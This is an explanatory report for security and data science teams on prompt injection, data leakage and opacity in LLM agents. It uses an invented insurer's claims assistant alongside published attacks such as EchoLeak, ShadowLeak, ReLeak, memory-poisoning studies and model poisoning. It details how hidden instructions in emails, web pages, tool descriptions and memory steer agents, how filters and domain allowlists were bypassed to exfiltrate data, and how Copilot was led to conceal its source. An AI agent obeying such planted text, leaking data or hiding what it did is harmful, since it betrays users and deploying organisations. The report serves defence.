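# Prompt injection, data leakage and unpredictable behaviour in deployed language models: what security and data science teams need to work out together

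## What a deployed language model consists of, and what each team knows about it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. On its own it can only produce text. Organisations make it useful by connecting it to a mailbox, a document store, a customer database or software that makes payments, for example. Most parts of such a deployment are ordinary software, much of which the organisation already had before it added the model.

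Connecting a language model to other systems carries three risks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Leakage is the disclosure of private data to someone with no right to see it, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Opacity is the difficulty of predicting or explaining a model's output from its inputs, its code or its own account of what it did. All three depend on both the model and the systems around it. Usually, data scientists look after the model and security staff look after the systems.

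### The claims assistant, an invented example

Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers an assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads the email that customers send to the claims address, searches the company's internal files, drafts replies for a handler to check and send, and can update claim records. The files hold policy wordings, a claims handbook, notes from the adjusters who assess damage, and medical reports for injury claims. Changes to a record take effect at once, because the developers removed a confirmation box that the handlers found tiresome. Before launch, the data scientists fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of chosen text, in this case old letters to customers, so that the drafts would sound like the company.

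The claims assistant is an agent, which is an LLM that can call software tools and act on their results over several steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The claims assistant already goes beyond that advice, because medical reports are sensitive and claim records help determine who gets paid.

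### One request, from email to draft

A handler opens the claim for a flooded kitchen and asks for a reply to the customer's latest email. The application, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given for one response. The system prompt comes first and contains the application developer's standing instructions. At this insurer, the instructions are to keep a polite tone, make no promises of payment and restrict each reply to the claim of the person who sent the email. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the handler's request.

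The application converts all this to tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of "cryptocurrency", which splits into three tokens, while a common word like "the" stays whole. A typical vocabulary has between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A few are markers that have no meaning in ordinary language and show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins.

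The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, a step called sampling. The temperature setting controls how likely sampling is to pick something other than the most probable token. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation until it produces a token that means stop.

Sampling involves chance, so the same context can yield two different drafts. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent can also take different actions on prompts that look identical. This is partly because of sampling and partly because the rest of the context or the surrounding systems may have changed. The deployer cannot always lower the temperature setting. Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out of requests to the successors of its Claude Fable 5.1 model, and some values return an error.

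For the flooded kitchen, the model first produces a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. OpenAI (2025) documents one such format for its gpt-oss models, using a weather lookup as the example. The model writes the name of the lookup function and a city, ends with a marker that signals a call, and stops. Only outside software contacts the weather service. It runs the lookup, adds the result to the context as a new message, and starts the model again on the whole lengthened sequence.

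In the claims assistant this loop runs three times. The first call fetches the customer's email. The second searches the internal files and returns a page of the policy and two notes from an adjuster. Searching a store of documents and adding the matches to the context before the model answers is called retrieval. On the third call, the application changes the claim's status to show that the insurer is waiting for a repair quote. The model then writes the letter, and the application displays it on the handler's screen. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI advises developers not to show that text to users, because it has not trained the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer. Whoever wrote the display code therefore partly decides what the handler sees.

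By the time the letter appears, the context holds words from the developer, the handler, the customer and the colleagues who wrote the retrieved documents, all in one sequence of tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a software vendor's page from June 2026, lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5. A whole claim file fits easily, so a developer has little technical reason to limit what goes in.

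Training text shaped the model before the request arrived. Anthropic describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. A pretrained model is not yet very good at following instructions, and fine-tuning is one way developers improve it. So a customer's address in a draft could come from the files in the context or from an old letter that the data scientists used for fine-tuning.

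### Boundaries and access

Security staff would draw the same request as a series of trust boundaries, points where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of a system. Anyone with the claims address can send text to the mailbox. When the application copies an email into the context, it places a stranger's words next to the developer's.

OpenAI's format ranks messages for cases where instructions conflict. OpenAI's own system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's text, the model's earlier output and tool results. The customer's email arrives through a tool, so it ranks last. But the model has to apply that ranking itself. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current LLMs enforce no security boundary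 between instructions and data inside a prompt, and traces the problem to next-token prediction.

The tool call is a better place for a check. When the model's output includes a call to change a claim, ordinary code can look up whether this handler may edit this claim, refuse if not, and apply the same rule every time. OpenAI notes that specifying an output format in the prompt influences the model, but a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the format during sampling. Similarly, the line in the insurer's system prompt about sticking to one customer's claim influences the model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

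What an attacker could gain depends on what the system's components can access. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. ASD's ACSC gives two examples of designers ignoring this: an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The invented insurer made the same mistake. Its file search runs under a single account that can open every claim in the company, because setting up permissions for each handler would have delayed the launch.

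The worst use of such an account is exfiltration, moving data out of an organisation to a place the attacker controls. The US government defines the term a little more widely, as "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", without mentioning an attacker (quoted in *Exfiltration*, an entry in OpenSSF's open-source security glossary, 2025). Under the narrower definition, a handler who sends a draft containing the wrong customer's details has leaked data but not exfiltrated it.

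### What each team knows

Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) observed in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* that data scientists have well-established jobs training and testing models, whereas a model's security may fall to cybersecurity staff as one more part of system security. They argued that everyone concerned should share the defence.

At the insurer, the data scientists know which letters went into the fine-tuning and what personal details those letters contained. They know which version of the model is running, when it last changed and how they have configured it. They also run the evaluations, which are sets of test cases with a method of scoring. These check, for instance, whether a draft cites the right policy clause. Every email in the test set came from a customer with a real claim, and nobody thought to include one written in bad faith.

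The security staff know who attacks insurers and what the attackers want. They also know which accounts can open which files, where data can leave the network, and what the logs record. They know much less about how the model behaves. They could not say whether it follows a rule in the system prompt 90% of the time or 99.9%, or whether last month's new version changed that.

Suppose a director asks whether an outsider could get another customer's medical report out of the assistant. The data scientists can report that, across 500 test emails, no draft mentioned the wrong customer. That doesn't answer the question, because none of the emails tried to extract another customer's information, and the data scientists don't know that the file search can open every claim. The security staff know about the account that allows this access and dislike it. But the old search program used the same account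 for years without trouble, because it ran only the queries that employees typed. Whether the account has become dangerous depends on how readily the model follows instructions in an email, and the security staff have no figure for that.

The teams need to know the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a stated test. If 6 of 200 hostile test emails got a medical report into a draft, the rate would be 3%. Data scientists know how to run such a test. They are less likely to know what a competent attacker would write, or whether the mail server would let one person send a thousand variations, which would make a 3% rate much more alarming.

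Logs have a similar gap. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity. An analyst at the insurer would likewise see the assistant's account making a routine update to a claim record. The cause of the update is in the context, which only the data scientists keep copies of.

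It is hard to tell how common this division is in real organisations, and the most concrete figures are old. All 28 organisations in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) described the security of AI systems as important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on them. Most security engineers could not detect or respond to such attacks, and many analysts assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries were already secure. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarises earlier research on the data science side, in which Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 participants and concluded that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality took priority.

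Newer evidence points the same way but is weaker. David C reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications wrongly think prompt injection is related to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into, say, a web form. This is only one expert's impression, though he is well placed to form it. The US standards institute NIST has been consulting both professions on joint guidance. Its *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview* records limited overlap in their training, different terminology and unclear ownership of AI risk. NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop* reports that participants in April 2025 wanted a common vocabulary, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the need for one came up again in January 2026. People who attend such workshops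 probably care about the problem already, so their complaints are a poor guide to its size. The complaint about vocabulary is plausible, though. In OpenAI's format, what most people call the system prompt goes in the "developer message", not the "system message", so two colleagues could discuss the wrong text for some time before noticing.

Ready-made protection could ease the shortage of expertise. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls for it because developers often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to users who cannot fully assess the risks. For example, a developer who is not an expert in prompt injection could add a hardened sandbox, a closed environment that limits the harm a program can do. The insurer should use such tools where it can get them, but someone there will still have to work out which claim files a handler may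 open through the assistant, and whether the assistant needs to change records at all.

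## How prompt injection works

Suppose a customer of the insurer has a genuine claim for a flooded kitchen and also wants to read the medical report from a neighbour's injury claim. The customer emails the claims address with a question about a plumber's invoice. Below the question, in white type on a white background, the customer asks the assistant to retrieve the neighbour's report and include its contents in the reply. A handler who opens the email sees only the question about the invoice.

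The application copies the email's text into the context only when a handler asks for a draft, and places it between markers that show it came from a tool. The copy doesn't keep text colours, so the white paragraph looks like any other.

After an ordinary email, the model's most probable continuation might be a search for the policy wording on water damage. The extra paragraph makes a search for the neighbour's claim more probable, because developers train these models to try to fulfil requests. If the model generates that search, the application runs it under the account that can open every claim, and the medical report enters the context. The model can then include the report in the draft, where a careful handler might notice it. But if the paragraph had requested a change to a claim record, the handler could not have stopped it, because those changes take effect at once.

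The mail server delivered an email, and the search tool ran a search that its account had permission to run, so the attack required no break-in. It succeeded because the ranking of messages failed as a control. That ranking should have put a tool result below the developer's instruction to discuss only the sender's claim.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes a reason why role markers don't reliably determine whom a model treats as the speaker. The experiments use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to measure whom the model represents as the speaker of a passage. To train the probes, the researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers, not style. They found that the model represents injected text as the role it imitates and gives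 it that role's privileges. The cues include the text's style, its position and even a plain statement of who is speaking, all of which an attacker controls.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The customer's email is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the assistant and places the text in something the model will read. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) defines direct injection as an attacker supplying text to the model to override or get around the system's instructions. A handler would be attempting direct injection if they typed a request designed to defeat the rule about one customer per reply. The insurer knows who its handlers are and can limit what each one may open. With indirect injection, an honest employee sets off the attack by doing their job.

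Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's rules, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. An injection can work without breaking any of those rules. Looking up a claim and putting details from it in a letter is the assistant's normal work, and it is wrong here only because of who asked. A model that refused every dangerous request could therefore still be open to injection. The two can also occur together. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails.

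The software developer Simon Willison introduced the name "prompt injection" in a September 2022 blog post about attacks on GPT-3. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker reaches a model through the data that an application retrieves for it, in *Not what you've signed up for*.

### The comparison with SQL injection

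SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A website that looks up customers by surname might build each command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs that too. Parameterised queries fix this by having the developer send the command with a gap in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text as a surname, whatever it contains. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

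Prompt injection looks like the same mistake as SQL injection, and David C considers that resemblance dangerous because it suggests the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers could enforce the difference. An LLM receives both as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to give priority to their instructions, but these measures add a distinction that the technology doesn't have built in. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and proposes that developers treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy".

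A classical confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than the person making a request and wrongly uses them on that person's behalf. Suppose the insurer has an archiving program that can write to every folder. A clerk with no access to the payments folder asks the program to save a letter there under the same name as the list of approved payments. The program checks only its own permission, so it overwrites the list. Checking the clerk's permission instead prevents this every time, because the program receives the clerk's identity separately from the request.

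One of the attacks published in July 2026 is close to this classical kind, although Manifold Security, which discovered it, classed it as indirect prompt injection. Manifold found that other browser extensions could operate Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by forging a mouse click (The Hacker News, 2026). The assistant starts one of nine fixed tasks when someone clicks a certain button on Anthropic's site, but the code never checked whether a person had made the click. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In the default mode the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently.

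The attacker in this case writes no text for the model to misread. The flaw behaves the same way with three Claude models, and Manifold proposed fixing it with one line of code that rejects artificial clicks. Anthropic had not shipped the fix by mid-July, eight releases after Manifold reported the problem. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), researchers later showed that a single extension could hijack AI features in five browser products.

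When the model reads a customer's email, it has no separate, reliable record of who is asking for what, so it has to infer this from the text.

### What the NCSC's argument establishes

The argument that prompt injection can't be ruled out is strong. If the customer's words are kept from acting as the developer's only by how much weight the model gives them, labelling and training can't turn that weighting into a rule. The insurer therefore can't promise that an email will never act as an instruction. This applies to current LLMs, and David C leaves room for doubt about future ones.

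However, his statement that an LLM makes no distinction between data and instructions is too strong if taken literally. The probe experiments suggest that models do represent who is speaking, partly from cues that an attacker can fake, so one model could resist injection better than another. Next-token prediction doesn't determine whether an attack works half the time or once in ten thousand attempts, and developers can lower the rate through training and filters.

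A low attack success rate helps but may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If 3% of hostile emails succeeded and each attempt were independent, a customer who sent 100 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. If 0.1% succeeded, the chance would be about 10%.

The argument also allows for ordinary code outside the model to limit the damage, which David C recommends. He cites a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the insurer, the assistant would lose access to the neighbour's file as soon as the customer's email entered the context, however the model responded to it. It would also lose access to the adjuster's notes on the customer's own claim, which customers don't normally see. Handlers need those notes, so the insurer might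 have to settle for a weaker rule. Where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool.

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's description of how these attacks cause harm. An injection turns the assistant into a confused deputy, which then calls a tool automatically. The insurer's developers made automatic calls possible when they removed the confirmation box.

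### The ways in

Email is the obvious way to attack the claims assistant because anyone who knows the address can send a message. Notebookcheck describes demonstrations from August 2026 in which the security company Zenity attacked Claude in Chrome with one prepared email. When asked to summarise the inbox, a routine request, the assistant gave away the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker. Confirmation boxes don't always prevent this, since the attack worked even in the mode where the assistant asks before acting. Zenity also used calendar invitations, which strangers can send almost as easily as email.

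Any agent that browses the web can be attacked through the pages it reads. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports a test in which four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks aimed at personal data. Attacks can also do more than expose data. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's digest, summarises an attack by researchers at Intezer on Kiro, a programming tool from Amazon Web Services. One-pixel text on a web page led Kiro to rewrite its own configuration file and start a server that the attacker controlled. The configuration file wasn't adequately protected. An agent that reads web pages shouldn't be able to change such a file unsupervised. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

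Documents carry the same risk, especially when outsiders write them. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that gets its author through an automated screening. Attackers can also use images if the model accepts them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists attacks that hide their payload in an image as noise, and Cao and colleagues built VPI-Bench, a benchmark for visual attacks on agents that operate a computer. An insurer receives photographs with many of its claims, and a text-only filter would miss any attack hidden in them.

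Tool descriptions are easier to overlook because they look like part of the software. A model reads them to decide which tool to use and when, so whoever writes them has some influence over the model. Attackers can hide instructions in them, and even without an attacker, the text can change after a security team has approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, the add-ons that link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services, for about six weeks to the end of June 2026. Of these, 931 changed. Their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 283 connectors began to place their own instructions in the model's context.

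PromptArmor sells monitoring for this problem, and most of the changes counted are probably harmless. But one connector's new instructions direct the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and that feedback could include any confidential material the user was working on.

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) groups the connector study and the forged clicks with two other findings from July, one of which isn't prompt injection. In that one, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 poisoning a freely downloadable model, and needed only ten tainted training examples to make it write code with a hidden security hole. The attacker's text went into the training data rather than the context, so a security analyst could read the whole context and find nothing wrong. Any defence has to start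 with the people who chose the model and its training data.

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another survey, notes that a compromised output can then pass the attack along by acting as an instruction or as evidence. Adversa AI summarises a study in which agents carried out harmful tasks when the request presented them as already approved by another agent. If the insurer added a second agent to release payments, that agent's software would need to check for the approval itself rather than rely on the first agent's report.

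### Stored memory

Many personal assistants keep notes between sessions. If a hostile email plants a false note there, the attack can continue in later sessions without the email. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes a test in which an agent processed an inbox containing three useful details and a fake notice about routing outgoing mail. The agent saved the false claim beside the genuine details without marking it as less trustworthy. In a later session, it acted on the claim and added the attacker's chosen recipient to a message. In a repeat of the test, a monitor reviewed what the agent wrote to memory and approved the false note.

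In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this kind of attack on five agents and four models. About 98% of the hostile messages got into memory, and about 60% later affected what the agent did. The 98% figure is probably due more to the agents' design than to clever writing, since such agents tend to save every interaction.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a harder test. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. The attack succeeded only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it in a new session. To write the emails, the researchers trained a separate model against their own imitation of a typical agent. When the agent checked its mail on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of the 56 test cases with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.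 When a user asked the agent to check, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%.

Five styles of handwritten attack never succeeded against either model. A team that had tested only with handwritten attacks would have concluded that the models were immune. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, did better because it tended to include its reasoning in its replies, which gave the attack away. When a user was present, it stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the attack's full success rate was only 21.4%.

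The claims assistant has no separate memory, but it can write to claim records. If a later search returns those records, they work much like a memory. A false entry that began in a customer's email would then appear as the insurer's own data.

### False claims in place of orders

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker wants the model to do something other than its task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that leave the task unchanged but corrupt its result. It defines indirect prompt injection as planted text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make.

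The customer with the flooded kitchen is a legitimate source for when the water came in. A lie about that is ordinary misinformation, which the insurer needs independent evidence to detect. But the customer has no authority over what the policy pays. If an email misstates the policy limit and the assistant drafts an offer using the false limit, the attack has succeeded, even though the email contains no instruction.

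The researchers built 90 cases in three simulated settings: an office assistant, a bot that maintains open-source software, and an agent that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In one case, the user asks the agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and says that the order record determines the refund. The authorised refund in the record is $899.99, while the amount claimed in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99. For each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied which of the agent's beliefs the planted text targeted. They tested five models on the resulting attacks, 1,343 with a single target and 90 that combined several.

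The table gives average success rates for the single-target attacks, first with no defence and then with a defence that detects and removes suspicious text.

| What the planted text misrepresents | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of the task | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
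| The meaning of something observed | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The detector removed most of the injected text about the agent's goal, which most resembles the injections in earlier tests. False facts often got through because they read like the evidence the agent was supposed to collect. Another defence, which restricts the agent's tool calls according to a policy, barely helped, with 15.4% of all attacks succeeding compared with 17.0% without any defence. Such a policy can miss attacks that misuse a permitted tool, for example by making the agent refund the wrong amount. CaMeL, the strictest of the seven defences, tracks where each value came from. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks even when there was no attack.

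These rates may not carry over to a real deployment. Every request helped the models by naming the source that should settle the matter, which busy employees often won't do. But the researchers also matched each attack to its task, which a real attacker can't see in advance. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

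Jeong and Xing (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a related method from July, in which the attacker's text imitates data that the agent trusts, such as an identifier, a label of origin or the format of a tool's response. A customer might make part of an email look like the end of one tool result and the start of another. Jeong and Xing attribute the weakness to agents not isolating trusted data from untrusted data. This extends the NCSC's point, because an agent that separated instructions from data would still receive data it should not trust.

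### Instructions in fragments

An attacker can also spread an instruction across separate places. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each instruction into two incomplete fragments, buried them in thousands of tokens of filler, and added a cue for the agent to find and combine them. An automated search then revised the fragments and the cue based on the agent's responses, with up to 129 runs for each attack.

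The tests covered seven models on tasks involving email, Slack and GitHub. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the fragmented attack succeeded in 61.4% of trials on average. The same search using a complete instruction and no filler succeeded in 32.8%, and a version of the fragmented attack without the search succeeded in 5.1%. On the four models where the method gained most, fragments never worked without filler but worked 75.3% of the time with it. Adding filler to a complete instruction slightly lowered its success rate, from 29.3% to 25.3%. It isn't obvious why the combination is so much more effective than fragments or filler alone.

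The attack's success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded in 91.4% of trials on Gemma-4-31B and 8.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna. On GPT-4.1 it hardly beat the complete instruction. The search requires the attacker to run the target agent repeatedly and watch its tool calls. An outsider could not normally do this with an insurer's private system, although someone who bought the same product might get similar access.

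Lee and colleagues then placed the two fragments in separate tool results, with some repetition and an extra passage encouraging the agent to connect them. The attack still succeeded in 40.7% of trials with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. For the insurer, the separate results could be two emails a customer sent a week apart. A filter that checked each email separately would find no complete instruction in either.

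## How an injected instruction gets data out

An attacker who gets a model to look up a neighbour's medical report can't yet read it, because the text is in the model's context on the insurer's own systems. The attack also has to send the text somewhere the attacker can read it, and the best-known attacks on Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants differ mainly in how they do this.

### The lethal trifecta

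In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could control. Almost anything can serve as the way out, including a tool that sends requests to another company's software, loads an image, or shows the user a link.

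Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders never receives the attacker's instruction. An agent with no private data may follow the instruction, but it has nothing worth sending. An agent that can't reach the outside may collect the data as instructed, but the data stays inside the organisation. These protections work even when the model fails to resist injection, which is useful because nobody can promise that it always will. Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

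The claims assistant has all three capabilities. It can open every claim, it reads email from anyone, and its drafts go out to customers. The insurer can't remove the incoming email or the replies, because answering email is the assistant's job. The insurer could restrict each reply to the address the customer wrote from, which would stop a stranger from having the report sent elsewhere. But it wouldn't stop the customer with the flooded kitchen, who is both the attacker and the proper recipient of the reply. The remaining option is to limit the assistant's access to private data. If it could open only the sender's own claim, the customer could steal little except the adjuster's notes on that claim.

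The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction can also change a claim record without sending any data out, so an agent that lacks one of the three capabilities can still do harm.

Users often combine the three by accident. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets people mix tools from different makers. Each maker may have checked its own tool without anyone checking the combination. Sometimes a single tool combines all three. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers store code. The server could read both private code and public issues, which an attacker can post. It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private code.

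Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, with products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic in between. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This leaves the model as vulnerable to injected instructions as before, so an attacker who finds another route can get data out again.

### Data in a web address

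Many of these exits depend on how browsers work. A web address can have extra text at the end, and the browser sends that text to the server when it requests a page or a picture. Whoever runs the server can then read the text in its log, even if the picture never existed. So if an attacker gets an assistant to write an address on the attacker's server with a password at the end, the attacker receives the password when any software requests that address.

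A link sends data out only when someone clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this type that a researcher discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. The data left when the user clicked. An image suits an attacker better because the browser loads it automatically.

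### EchoLeak, control by control

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found an attack, which they called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

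The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email. To make that more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on subjects that staff often ask about, such as parental or sick leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. Once the email was in the context, Copilot followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could find there and wrote it into an address on the researchers' server. Microsoft had several controls that should have prevented this.

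The **injection classifier** is a model trained to recognise prompt injections, and Microsoft put it in place to stop them before they reached Copilot's own model. The researchers got past it with an email that never mentioned Copilot or AI and gave instructions that seemed to be meant for the employee. Ordinary office email is full of requests, so a classifier can't block every message that contains one. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which leaves developers with little to train a classifier on.

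**Link removal.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers before the employee saw them. This should have caught the address even after the classifier failed. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatted text that has more than one way to write a link. Microsoft's filter removed links written the usual way but missed another form. The researchers now had an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

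**Automatic image loading.** The filter had the same gap for images, so the researchers replaced the link with an image. Images load automatically for convenience, so the user no longer had to click anything for the attack to work.

**The list of permitted domains.** The browser still blocked the image, because the researchers' server wasn't in the page's content security policy, Microsoft's list of domains the page may load things from. Many of Microsoft's own services were on the list, so the researchers searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They first found a SharePoint service that did so only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then a Teams service that did so unconditionally. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the researchers' server. The browser enforced the policy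 correctly, but the policy could protect the data only if whatever was sent to a Microsoft domain stayed with Microsoft.

Copilot also normally names the sources it used, which could have led a suspicious employee to the email. The researchers included an instruction not to refer to the email, presented as a compliance rule, and Copilot left the email out of the sources it named.

Aim Labs reported all this to Microsoft. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, the first repairs came in April 2025 and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and knew of no attacks on customers.

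Willison's list shows that researchers had been demonstrating data theft by prompt injection in commercial products for two years before EchoLeak, which contradicts Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case in a production system. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that it was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no specific behaviour from the user and not restrict what the attacker could take. Ravia also writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs had a reason to stress this, because it belonged to a company that sells protection for AI systems, but nothing in the public account of the fix suggests that customers could have made it themselves.

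Ravia sees the central fault as letting text from outside the company direct the model to information inside it. He calls this an "LLM scope violation", a version of the confused deputy. Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack would have failed if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. That restriction would remove untrusted content from the trifecta, but it would also make Copilot less useful to employees whose projects involve people outside the company, probably most employees.

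ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, worked without the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the agent was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so a company searching its own network logs could have found no trace of the theft.

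### ReLeak: three more exits from the same product

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks) published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three start with an email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but each sends the data out by a different route.

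The image route most resembles EchoLeak. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Microsoft's Bing search service passed the information to the attacker's server. Bing was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025, as was the Teams service that relayed data in EchoLeak. More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Bing could be used in the same way.

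The file route used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents. Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's own software later requested the link while processing the file in the background. The employee didn't need to open the document. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. Someone could therefore have watched the whole conversation, seen nothing wrong and closed the window before the theft.

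The most direct route was through the sandbox where Copilot can run Python code it writes. Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got around the isolation, and the code sent the data straight to an outside server.

| Route | CVE number | Patched in 2026 | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6 |
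| Files that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | None confirmed |
| Image addresses | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | None confirmed |

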